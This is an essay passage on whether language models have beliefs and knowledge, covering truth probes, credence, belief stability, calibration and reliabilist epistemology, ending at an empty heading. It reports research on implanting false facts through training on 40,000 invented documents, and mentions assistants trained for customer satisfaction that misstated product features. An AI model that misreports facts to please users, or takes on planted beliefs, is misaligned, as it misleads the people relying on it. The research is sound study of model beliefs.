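Coherence means that the representation roughly respects logic and probability, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence. If it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Otherwise it would be hard to say what the model believed about the cup. Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. A representation might be accurate about simple sentences on every subject and affect the model's answers, and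 lack only coherence, because it marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

Uniformity means that researchers can read the representation in the same way across subjects, so they could use a probe trained on settled facts to find out what a model believes about unsettled questions. A model could fail this test by storing the truth about cities along one direction and the truth about numbers along another, even if it used both well. Marks and Tegmark found a smaller difference of this kind between the direction for statements that a city is in a certain country and the direction for statements that it isn't. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model with separate representations would still have beliefs in some sense. Uniformity is mainly a condition for finding beliefs, so a better method of reading activations might reveal uniformity that a linear probe had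 missed.

The last criterion is use, which steering experiments test. A network could contain an accurate, coherent and uniform record of which sentences are true and never use it.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on whole layers and on single attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. In large models, the probes were accurate, and steering along their directions reliably changed what the models did. Training the probes on diverse data gave directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate across models. The results were especially good for single heads. This fits *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), which found that probes on the outputs of attention heads consistently did better than probes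 on layers.

These results make Levinstein and Herrmann's early pessimism seem much less justified. The evidence is weakest on coherence, where the first probes failed. A low coherence score could mean that the model's representation is inconsistent or that the probe reads a consistent representation badly, and these would have very different implications for belief. The uniformity result also needs care, because training a probe on many subjects favors a direction that works for all of them. To show that the network relies on that direction, researchers would have to steer along it in each subject and see whether the answers change.

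### How strong and how stable

People hold some beliefs more firmly than others, so a theory of belief should also say what a model's credences, or degrees of belief, are. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose to get them from the probabilities a model gives to the next token, without training a probe. Roughly, under their Minimal Assent Connection, a model's credence in a claim depends on how strongly it is inclined to assent to that claim. For example, suppose a model is asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "No" 0.06. One could then take its credence to be 0.90/0.96, or about 0.94.

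Measuring credence by token probabilities avoids the problem of deciding which direction to read and applies to every claim in the same way. But assent is a behavior, so training can change it without changing anything else. If developers rewarded a model for telling customers that every product was excellent, its probability of saying "Yes" would rise even if the states it used to recommend products to the company's own buyers stayed the same. Token probabilities are a good measure of credence only if the model has no strong tendency to say things for reasons other than believing them.

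Two beliefs can also be equally strong when considered separately while one is much easier to dislodge. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. They used a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither, and counted a model as believing the first kind, disbelieving the second and suspending belief about the third. The stability of a belief P is then

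γ(P) = the share of other statements x, among those the model doesn't disbelieve, for which P(P | x) > t

P(P | x), the probability that statement P is true given statement x, was estimated by applying a probe to the model's activations on a sentence of the form "Given x, P". The threshold t is the lowest probability of being true among the statements that the probe counted as beliefs. If there are 200 other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve, and P's probability stays above t given 150 of them, the stability of P is 0.75.

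Dies and colleagues measured this in 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion weights. The median model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. They also challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. In 30 of the 36 pairings of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more on average than stable beliefs with the same probability. So stability measured inside the models gives some indication of the kind of giving way that Sokol and colleagues observed from outside.

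A belief, as the study defines it, can be quite weak. With three categories, a statement can count as a belief when the probe gives it only a 0.4 probability of being true, if the other two categories are at 0.3 each. The study also assumes that the probe's classifications are the model's beliefs, so its results can make this assumption more useful but can't test it directly.

### Implanting a false fact

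If researchers could give a model a new belief, they would know what it was supposed to believe and could check whether it behaved accordingly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join a group of countries. Others were harder to believe, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. They compared three methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B:

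- They told the model the claim in its instructions, choosing the most convincing of 20 versions.
- They edited the weights that seemed to store the relevant fact.
- They trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents in which the claim was true, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

The tests of generality used tasks in which the false claim mattered but didn't appear. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A model might have to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens get. Both the instructed models and those trained on documents generally used the false claims, though less so when the claims were outrageous. The model trained on documents about inverse-cube gravity even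 changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Editing the weights often produced one consequence of a claim without the others.

The two more successful methods performed differently in tests of robustness. Slocum and colleagues warned the models that their training had included something false, asked them to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The instructed models often gave up the claim, while the models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was outrageous, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Letting Qwen 3-32B, another model trained on documents, reason for longer made almost no difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that even models specially trained to absorb facts from their instructions gave them up when users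 kept pushing back.

The results also show that a truth probe alone can't establish whether a model believes a claim. Except for the most outrageous claims, a standard probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, even in the instructed models, which dropped the claim under pressure. Slocum and colleagues then trained a more demanding probe on a smaller model, to look for any direction that separated the false claims from true ones. It picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but none of those about events after the training data ended, and only two of the five about earlier events. The probe may have succeeded partly by detecting that the invented documents used more words expressing surprise, so its success doesn't show that the model disbelieved the claims.

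The trained model used the inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A person who did this might be assuming the law for the sake of the problems, or might have failed to connect two things she had learned. It would be misleading to say simply that the model believed the law, or that it didn't.

### Believing and supposing

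A model told to assume that cakes bake at 450 °F may be much like the driver who supposed her tank was half full. A truth probe that responds to what is true under the current assumptions won't distinguish such a supposition from a belief.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a truth probe's output for a sentence can depend on related sentences before it. That dependence may be appropriate, because a reader who learns that someone has painted a cup red should change her belief about the cup. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied a clearer case. A model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. The paper traces this to one mechanism that holds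 a colour and another that selects which colour the question calls for. When the researchers exchanged the contents of the first mechanism between questions about belief and questions about reality, the answer moved 87 to 95 per cent of the way towards the substituted colour in three models, according to the paper's project page. A probe of the first mechanism alone might detect "blue" without showing whether the cup is blue or Anna merely thinks so.

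Other evidence suggests that truth probes can sometimes detect pretence. In *When role playing do models believe what they say*, researchers trained models to speak as people from the past, who held false beliefs common in their time. The models' statements changed, but the truth probes' scores for those falsehoods barely moved towards "true". So a probe may be able to tell a belief from an adopted persona but not from a premise in the instructions.

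Chalmers thinks researchers should find out a system's attitudes as well as which concepts are active in it, as The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* explains. If the concept of war is active in a model, the model might believe that a war is happening, want one to start, or just be summarising a novel. Chalmers imagines a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they occur. During a game of chess, it might record that the system has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, and then forms the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible because a system could have infinitely many attitudes, but a log could cover those active at a given moment.

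For the cake example, such a log would have to record whether the model judges that cakes bake at 450 °F or only supposes it. A truth probe gives the claim a score but doesn't show which attitude the model has towards it. The four criteria don't show this either, since a good supposition can be coherent, work across many subjects and guide what the model writes. Accuracy doesn't help, because people can suppose truths. A judgement, unlike a supposition, seems to keep affecting unrelated tasks after a particular calculation is over and to be open to change by evidence, and researchers could test for both properties.

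It is less clear whether this would amount to endorsement. Suppose a company keeps a database in which every sentence is marked true or false. The staff keep it accurate, one program removes contradictions, and another uses the same marks to answer customers' questions on any subject. The database meets all four criteria quite well, and the marks stay in place from one customer to the next. But few people would say the system endorses anything. A functionalist about belief could accept that it has beliefs in a small way, and Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that a representation meeting their criteria is usefully "belief-like."

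Hofweber and colleagues help explain what might be missing by distinguishing an irrational person, who breaks the norms of coherence, from a toaster, to which those norms don't apply. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion tests whether a representation is coherent, not whether incoherence would be a failing. Hofweber and colleagues think incoherence can be a failing in a model whose post-training rewarded truthfulness, because truth then becomes part of what its states are supposed to achieve. That gives the states a standard, but as with functions in general, it leaves open whether the model treats the standard as its own.

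Endorsing a claim also means being open to challenge, and robustness tests measure only part of this. A model that kept its claim about cakes whatever anyone said would get a perfect score. It wasn't necessarily unreasonable for Slocum and colleagues' models to keep the claim, since they had been trained on 40,000 documents supporting it and faced one opponent who denied it. A better test would challenge the same model with good and bad arguments of equal length and insistence. If the model gave up the claim and stopped setting its ovens to 450 °F after hearing that the documents were forgeries, but kept the claim when someone merely repeated that it was wrong, it would be doing much of what we expect from a person who endorses a claim.

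## Knowing, with and without a point of view

Someone who endorses a claim can usually say something in its favour, but several influential accounts of knowledge don't require this. On these accounts, whether a belief counts as knowledge depends on how it is connected to the facts, and the believer need not know anything about that connection. One of these accounts uses a good thermometer as its model of knowledge.

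### Beliefs that work like thermometers

The philosopher David Armstrong proposed this model in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973) for things people know without inferring them, such as that it is raining on them. A thermometer stuck at 21 degrees is right when the room happens to be at 21, but a good thermometer wouldn't read 21 unless the room were at 21, given how it works and where it hangs. Similarly, Armstrong thinks a true belief is knowledge if the believer's condition and surroundings are such that, by a law of nature, she wouldn't hold it unless it were true. She doesn't have to know what the law is.

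Dretske's account is similar but uses his theory of information. A woman knows that the room is at 21 degrees if the information that it is at 21 degrees causes or sustains her belief that it is. Dretske defines information so strictly that nobody could come to know from the eight-band thermometer which band the temperature is in, because the thermometer is wrong one time in fifty.

The most widely discussed account of this kind is Alvin Goldman's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out. Goldman wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using words like "evidence" or "reasonable", which he thought needed explaining themselves. He noticed that having good grounds isn't enough. Suppose Arthur justifiedly believes two things that together imply a third, but comes to believe the third only because he hopes it is true. His belief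 isn't justified, so it must matter how he arrived at it. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. Goldman therefore proposed two rules:

- If a reliable process, such as seeing, produces a belief without using other beliefs, the belief is justified.
- If someone infers a belief from others, it is justified provided that the others are justified and that this kind of inference usually leads from truths to truths.

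The reliability of a process is the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. Goldman leaves the reliability required for justification vague, but it is well above 0.5 and may be below 1. Someone who forms beliefs about the temperature by reading the eight-band thermometer therefore has justified beliefs, and a reliabilist about knowledge can say that she usually knows which band the temperature is in.

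All three accounts require belief (one of Armstrong's chapters is called "Knowledge entails true belief"), so none of them implies that the thermometer knows the temperature. But if a language model has beliefs, it could have knowledge under these accounts even if it couldn't defend any of those beliefs.

Another of Goldman's examples resembles the situation of a language model. Last year Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in a good newspaper. She still believes broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she read it. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified because of how she acquired it, and that it would be unjustified, or much less justified, if she had read the same thing in an untrustworthy paper. A model that answers from its weights usually has no record of its sources either. On Goldman's view this needn't matter, but it does matter whether training favored careful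 writers over careless ones.

It is hard to say how reliable a model's process is, because one can describe the process in many ways. A model might be right about 99 per cent of capital cities, 85 per cent of geography questions, and 60 per cent of all the questions people ask it. It is unclear which figure to use when judging its answer "Canberra". Philosophers call this the generality problem, and some think that every theory of justification faces it. For people, a natural approach is to look for the psychological process at work, such as seeing or remembering, and researchers could try something similar with models. *Defining Knowledge* suggests that it may become possible to tell the mechanisms a model uses to recall a fact from those it uses to guess. If so, a model could know that Canberra is the capital of Australia even if most of its other answers were guesses.

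### Norman and Mr Truetemp

Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that a reliable process isn't enough for knowledge, even in someone who clearly has beliefs. He imagined a man, Norman, who is perfectly clairvoyant about certain matters. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. He has no vision of the President there, and nothing else accompanies the belief. It is true, and his clairvoyance produced it.

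In an example by Keith Lehrer, a man called Mr Truetemp works much like a thermometer, but he has beliefs. A surgeon has put a tiny device in his head without telling him. It measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it, which he accepts without wondering where they come from. He has never checked them against a thermometer. Suppose he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit. Lehrer says that Mr Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know that it is correct, and so doesn't know the temperature.

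BonJour's argument, stated for Norman, goes as follows:

1. If reliabilism is true, every belief that a reliable process produces is justified.
2. A reliable process produced Norman's belief that the President is in New York.
3. So if reliabilism is true, Norman's belief is justified.
4. Norman's belief isn't justified, because from his point of view it came from nowhere.
5. Therefore, reliabilism is false.

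The second premise is true by the terms of the story, and the third step follows from the first two. Reliabilists must therefore either change their theory so that the first premise no longer holds, or explain why the fourth seems true when it isn't.

Goldman's later work suggests an explanation for the fourth premise. He thinks people keep a mental list of processes they have found reliable and another of processes they have found unreliable. When they hear about Norman, they notice that his clairvoyance resembles processes on the second list, such as telepathy, and they judge his belief unjustified even though the story says his power works. This is plausible as psychology, and it suggests that the judgement is better evidence about the people making it than about Norman. In a town where clairvoyants had given accurate flood warnings for a century, people would presumably judge him differently.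 Similarly, someone who has used a good chatbot for years and someone who has been misled by a bad one could disagree about whether the same answer is justified, even if they agree on how it was produced.

Jack Lyons changes the theory instead. He holds that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from what he calls a primal system. Such a system develops through a mixture of learning and innate constraints, and the believer can't inspect any reasoning behind its outputs. Eyesight qualifies, but a surgeon's implant doesn't. Lyons thinks that people hearing about Norman assume he acquired his power suddenly, perhaps from radioactive waste. A child who had grown up with the same power could be justified on this view, even though she could say no more in its favour than Norman can. So Lyons disagrees with BonJour about what is wrong with Norman. Training a language model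 is certainly a kind of learning, but it isn't clear whether the network's fixed structure is enough like an innate constraint to meet Lyons's condition.

Juan Comesaña adds a requirement that the belief rest on some evidence, and that forming such beliefs on such evidence be reliable. Norman has no evidence, so his belief doesn't meet this requirement. On this view, a model that has just read a weather report seems better placed than one that produces the temperature in Tokyo from its weights alone. But the view needs an account of evidence, and Comesaña takes evidence to consist of mental states, so we would first have to know whether the model has mental states. Bob Beddor, who thinks that combining reliability with evidence is a promising strategy, has proposed that a psychological state is a reason for a belief if some reliable process available to the believer tends to turn that state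 into the belief. This condition doesn't seem to require consciousness.

*Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that the existing replies fail and that reliabilists should appeal to higher-order defeat, which occurs when someone has reason to doubt that she formed her belief in a good way. An ordinary adult who suddenly had a firm belief about the President's whereabouts would have such a reason, because she would know that people don't normally find out such things by having them pop into their heads.

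This seems to be the best diagnosis of the two cases. A homing pigeon can tell which way home is without having any idea how it does so, and most people are willing to say that it knows the way. Like Truetemp, the pigeon cannot give any reason to think it is reliable, but unlike him, it has no reason to be suspicious. This diagnosis also avoids the trouble Sellars had with young children when he required observers to know that they are reliable. BonJour could reply that he stipulated that Norman has no reason for doubt. But it is hard to imagine a grown man like that, and if we manage to, he starts to seem more like the pigeon.

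If this is right, a system can know things without being able to assess its own reliability. A simple system with beliefs about the temperature and none about itself could know the temperature. A language model is in a different position because its training text contains many statements that language models make things up. Another of BonJour's clairvoyants, Maud, keeps trusting her power although other people have given her a lot of scientific evidence that no such power exists. A model that has beliefs and produces an obscure date with complete confidence seems more like Maud than Norman. It has reason to doubt the date unless it can also tell that this is one of its reliable answers.

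### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa responds to such cases by dividing knowledge into two levels. He compares believing to archery. A skilful shot can still hit the target by luck, for example if one gust of wind blows it off course and a second blows it back. Sosa calls a shot apt if it hits the target because of the archer's competence, and a belief apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. An apt belief is animal knowledge. For reflective knowledge, the believer must also aptly believe that the first belief is apt.

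In Sosa's terms, Truetemp has animal knowledge of the temperature if the implant counts as part of his competence, but he lacks reflective knowledge because he has no view about whether his temperature beliefs are reliable. People who disagree about whether Truetemp knows the temperature may therefore be talking about different levels of knowledge.

A question remains about which level of knowledge a given thinker has to reach. *Normative Defeaters and the Alleged Impossibility of Mere Animal Knowledge* (Melis, 2023) explains that animal knowledge is available to agents who can't assess their own attitudes, while reflective knowledge requires that ability. Many philosophers assume that adults have both kinds, since they form most of their beliefs without reflection. The paper discusses an argument that a subject who can reflect can't have animal knowledge alone. If that argument were sound,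 an assistant that could assess its answers but hadn't done so might fail to know something that a simpler system with the same record knew. This is less strange than it sounds, because we already expect more checking from those who are able to do it. For example, we criticise a doctor for not checking a dose but don't criticise a child for repeating it.

Sosa describes a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries. Even animal knowledge therefore seems to require something like trying to get things right, which a thermometer doesn't do. A model trained on tests that give no credit for "I don't know" may be trying only to score points, if it is trying to do anything. But a model aiming at points would give the same answers on such tests as one aiming at truth, and the two would differ only when they had to report their confidence.

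Truetemp's lack of reflection would also be a practical disadvantage. If the battery in his implant ran low and the readings drifted by 10 degrees, he would accept the new thoughts as readily as the old ones. A person with animal knowledge can be right for years and then start making errors without any warning.

### Knowing when one is right

Researchers often test whether a system can assess its own accuracy by checking its calibration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a weather forecaster. Over a year, he is perfectly calibrated if it rained on 80 per cent of the days when he gave rain a probability of 0.8, on 30 per cent of the days when he gave it 0.3, and so on. For a system that answers questions, the condition is

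P(the answer is right | the system's confidence is r) = r

for every level of confidence r that it uses.

Calibration isn't enough for good self-assessment. Goldman imagines someone who is right about 70 per cent of the matters on which she has an opinion, and who adopts a confidence of 0.7 in each opinion. She is perfectly calibrated, but she may have no good reason for that level of confidence in many of them. Jeffrey Dunn defends calibration by considering whether the process that produced her confidences would also have matched the facts in similar situations. A process that matched them only by chance would not have. Weng Hong Tang objects that a process can be well calibrated and still ignore relevant evidence.

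DeVilling's model with 70 per cent confidence in each of its trivia answers has the same limitation. Compare two invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| | Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 100 | 70 |
| Second model | 0.9 | 60 | 54 |
| | 0.4 | 40 | 16 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's confidence scores distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. A user who accepts only the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 will be right 90 per cent of the time, while with the first model she has no way to do better than 70 per cent. A model needs at least the second kind of self-assessment to have anything like reflective knowledge of a particular answer.

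Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart that compares the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answers of multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely after pre-training and less closely after reinforcement learning, a method of post-training. So a model can contain good information about its own chances of being right, and further training can make its probabilities a worse guide to those chances. GPT-4 is an OpenAI model from 2023, and newer training methods may have a different effect.

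A model may also fail to use such information when it speaks. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. The disagreement was a strong sign that it didn't know, but the model had no chance to notice because each answer came from a separate attempt. This single example shows that such failures can happen, but it is little evidence of how often they do. Smolin and Wilder found more systematic evidence that the best models' reported probabilities predict their decisions, but a model can act consistently on its probabilities even when they are inaccurate.

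Suppose a model gave a confidence with each answer that was both calibrated and informative. Would it then have reflective knowledge? Suppose also that Truetemp's surgeon fits a second device, which monitors the first and makes Truetemp feel more or less sure of his temperature thoughts as the first becomes more or less accurate. He now has accurate beliefs about both the temperature and how far to trust his temperature beliefs, but still has no idea why he has either kind of belief. Lehrer would surely say that nothing important has changed. Sosa's definition requires only that the second belief be apt, so if the devices count as part of Truetemp's competence, he has reflective knowledge. Sosa's answer seems better practically, because Truetemp would at least have a warning when the first device's battery ran low. But the case also shows that an accurate confidence score could be just another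 instrument reading, given without any understanding of why it is accurate.

Truetemp still can't explain his confidence, or work out whether to keep it when his situation changes. If he moved to a submarine, he couldn't ask whether the devices work under pressure. Suppose a model said it was unsure of a person's birthday because few people had written about them, and that it would be more sure of a head of state's birthday. It would be doing something more like reflection, provided that these considerations actually affected its confidence.

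### Cases of knowledge without belief

Everything so far has assumed that knowledge requires belief. If it doesn't, a system could know things even if it failed every test for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemology* lists Colin Radford, Colin McGinn and David Lewis among those who deny the requirement.

Radford's Albert, who thinks he is guessing the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, is the best-known case. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing that P*, add others. In one, a driver has learned that her usual road home is closed. She will say so if asked, but she drives towards it as usual when her mind is on something else. People readily say that she knows the road is closed. It is less clear that she believes it while driving towards it, at least on Schwitzgebel's view that believing something means having the right overall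 pattern of dispositions.

In a blog post on the paper *Knowing that p without believing that p*, one of its authors explains the difference with an idea from Gilbert Ryle. Ryle held that "know" refers to a capacity to get things right, while "believe" refers to a tendency. People can have a capacity without regularly exercising it. The driver can get the fact about the road right, but doesn't consistently tend to act on it.

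This idea fits some awkward findings about language models. Sokol and colleagues' models answered that Madrid is the capital of Spain, then withdrew that answer when a user appealed to friendship. On Ryle's view, they may have had the capacity to answer correctly without a steady tendency to do so, and might have known the fact without quite believing it. The same could be true of Broersen's chatbot, which recites the rules of chess and then breaks one. But a searchable atlas also has a capacity to produce right answers, so a defender of this view needs to say what kind of capacity counts as knowledge.

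A common reply to Radford is that Albert does believe the date, only tacitly. Something in his memory leads him to write "1603" and not "1588", and it works much as a belief would, except that it doesn't give him confidence. Similarly, one can say that the driver has a belief and sometimes forgets to use it. These replies are reasonable, but they loosen the idea of belief a good deal. If a stored state that merely guides someone's answers is a tacit belief, it is easier for a language model to have tacit beliefs too. Someone who uses the reply to defend the rule that knowledge requires belief can't then object that a model's states lack confidence or conviction.

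Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with severe memory loss who writes everything important in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and sets off. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook. In *Belief may not be a necessary condition for knowledge*, Katalin Farkas (2015) finds it easier to say that he knew this than that he believed it. If someone asks whether you know a friend's number, you might say "Sure" while reaching for your phone, but it would be odd to ask whether you have beliefs about the number.

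Critics of Clark and Chalmers object that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, and that the notebook is too easy to separate from Otto to be part of his mind. Farkas answers that such objections have less force against knowledge. Seeing that a vase is on the table depends on the vase and the light, and nobody objects that these are outside the head or that someone could remove them at any moment. Otto must still keep the notebook up to date and take his entries from good sources, so that its contents would be different if the facts were.

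One objection is that if Otto's entry had said 54th Street, he would have relied on it in exactly the same way and gone to the wrong place. A state that guides someone whether it is true or false seems to be just what people call a belief, and Otto's knowledge would be the case in which this belief is true. Farkas replies that some languages have another name for the false case. Hungarian speakers can say that Otto "rosszul tudja" the address, roughly that he knows it badly. She adds that showing that the true and false cases share a state of belief would take further argument. This is fair, but the similar role that true and false entries play in Otto's life is at least a start on that argument.

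Farkas's view gives little support to the claim that machines know things, since she says explicitly that phones and databases aren't knowers. Otto can know the address by means of a notebook because he is already a conscious person who acquires knowledge in other ways, and because he relies on the notebook constantly, reaches it easily and accepts what is written in it without hesitation. On her account, a person who used a well-maintained assistant in this way might know what it stored while the assistant itself knew nothing.

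### A machine that can't be insincere

Bernard Williams came closer to crediting a machine with knowledge. In *Deciding to believe*, he imagined a machine that takes in, stores and uses information about its surroundings, and produces statements that express what it has stored. The machine can't be insincere, because its statements come directly from its stored states, and any mismatch means it has broken down. A person can believe one thing and decide to say another, or to say nothing. Williams thought this ability was important to belief, so he didn't count the machine's states as beliefs in the full sense. But he saw much less of an obstacle to saying that the machine knows things. He thought philosophers had a deep prejudice that knowledge must be belief with something added.

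Williams's reason for denying belief to the machine applies less clearly to a modern chatbot. After training on customer satisfaction, the assistants in Liang and colleagues' shop often claimed features that their own data ruled out. An assistant that simply ignored its data could do the same, so this doesn't show insincerity, which requires deciding to say something other than what one believes. But it is no longer obvious that a machine's statements must either express its stored states or result from a malfunction. If a future system kept track of what was true and chose when to say so, Williams's argument would give no reason to deny that it had beliefs.

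Someone who thinks that knowledge requires belief can reply that Williams's machine knows only in an extended sense, as a ticket machine "knows" the fares. People readily say this without inferring that the machine understands what a fare is. But this reply needs a reason for calling the sense extended, other than the assumption that real knowledge requires belief. One possible reason is that when we say what the ticket machine knows, we describe only what we could find out from it, whereas saying that a traveller knows the fare also helps to explain what she does, such as bringing the right change. This reason counts less against Williams's machine than against the ticket machine, because Williams's machine uses what it stores.

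### Skills, faces and animals

Paul Churchland wanted a reliabilism without beliefs or even truth. Much of what people and animals know is how to do things, and a dog can know how to swim without accepting any propositions about water. Churchland therefore looked for something in a neural network that could replace true belief. As Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman explain, he treats each pattern of activity in a network's middle layer as a point in a space, so that similar patterns lie close together. A street map represents a city well if distances on it correspond to distances between real places. In the same way, a network represents its subject well if the distances between its points correspond to real similarities, so a single point can't succeed or fail alone. For Churchland, knowledge comes from a process that reliably produces patterns that succeed in this way.

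Guarini and colleagues tested the idea in 2011 on small networks that classified photographs of faces as male or female. They had 89 usable photographs, trained one network on 44 and another on the remaining 45, and tested each on the photographs it wasn't trained on. Both were right about 89 per cent of the time, but faces that were close together in one network weren't always close together in the other. Two further networks, trained on all 89 photographs, classified every one correctly and could still arrange them in different ways.

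The networks were equally reliable, and anyone could see this from their answers without looking at the spaces inside them. Guarini and colleagues conclude that being reliable doesn't consist in matching real similarities. At most, such matching may explain where reliability comes from, and even then there may be many good ways to arrange faces. They make the same point about a two-year-old called Jasmine. When people say she knows how to tell boys from girls, they mean that she does it well, and they have no opinion about how her brain arranges faces.

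This is a good objection to Churchland's definition, but it also makes it easier to say that a network knows how to do something. If only performance matters, the face classifiers have a skill, and so does a thermostat that keeps a house at 19 degrees. The usual reply is that having such a skill isn't the same as knowing that something is true. Knowing how to sort faces doesn't seem to involve believing that a particular face is a woman's. This reply works for a thermostat, but the boundary between skill and factual knowledge is less clear for a language model, whose skill is partly to say which propositions are true.

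Others have drawn similar conclusions from animals. McGinn, in *Is Belief Necessary For Knowledge?*, suggests that both animals and people know that physical objects surround them without ever having formed a belief about it. He calls belief a luxury and thinks that knowledge usually comes from more basic capacities. Munévar (2019), in *Biology and Gettier’s Paradox*, draws on Churchland to criticise philosophers for assuming that knowledge must be conscious, explicit and linguistic.

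McGinn's view depends on taking belief to be something grand, like a political conviction. Most philosophers use the word more broadly. In their sense, people believe that objects surround them without ever thinking about it, and a dog that walks round a table may believe that the table is there. The dispute about animals is then partly about which states should be called beliefs. It doesn't follow that a machine could have the capacities McGinn has in mind. An animal's knowledge of objects guides nearly everything it does, from eating to running away, and a system that only answers questions may have nothing comparable.

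### A survey of philosophers and computer scientists

*Defining Knowledge*, by Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, reports a survey of 105 people on what knowledge is and whether language models have it. About 53 were philosophers and 38 were computer scientists. Respondents rated five definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The table counts 4 or 5 as agreement and 1 or 2 as disagreement.

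| To know something is | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| to believe it truly | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| to believe it truly and with justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic state, which other concepts can't explain | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| to reach it through intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
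| to have a belief that helps one predict correctly | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The fourth definition, which is related to Sosa's account, is popular but hard for a machine to satisfy. *Defining Knowledge* interprets it to mean that the model must believe the claim only because it aims at the truth, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to test this.

The third definition's low score is harder to interpret. The paper takes the definition from Timothy Williamson, but under its version for language models, a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", which on one reading is whatever the model says. Williamson himself holds that nobody can know a falsehood, and that knowledge helps to explain what belief is. A philosopher could therefore reject the survey's version and still agree with Williamson.

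The paper also uses a small model, Llama-3-8B, to show how much the choice of definition matters. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The paper's version of the first definition requires consistent beliefs, so by that definition the model didn't know that platypuses are mammals. By the last definition it did, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always a good guide. It also passed the test for justified true belief, since it gave a correct explanation when asked to reason step by step.

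Neither the failure nor the last success is very convincing. Plenty of people who know that the platypus is a mammal would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't. And the explanation a model writes on request may not give the real reason for its answer. Freedman and Toni found this when models named the attribute that had supposedly decided their choices.

On the general questions, only 22 per cent of the philosophers and 7 per cent of the computer scientists denied that anything non-human can know. The question was deliberately vague, so many of the others may have been thinking of animals. The two groups disagreed more about language models:

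| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. Fierro and colleagues say that, despite the differences, language models emerge as having the potential to know in some sense. That summary is generous, since only about 37 per cent of the two groups combined said that models could know things even in theory. The answers also date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would think of today's models.

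Some of the disagreement may come from differences in expertise. The computer scientists reported understanding language models better than the philosophers did, and most of the philosophers reported understanding epistemology well, compared with 40 per cent of the computer scientists. Among computer scientists, 44 per cent thought that knowledge should be defined differently for humans and non-humans, and 34 per cent thought that the definition should be the same. Among philosophers, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Someone who wants a separate definition for machines can say that a model knows a fact without claiming that it knows it as a person does. Four of the five definitions in the survey require belief, so respondents who answered "no" may have doubted that models have beliefs at all or thought that their beliefs are of the wrong kind, but the survey didn't distinguish between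 these reasons.

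## Passing knowledge on without having it

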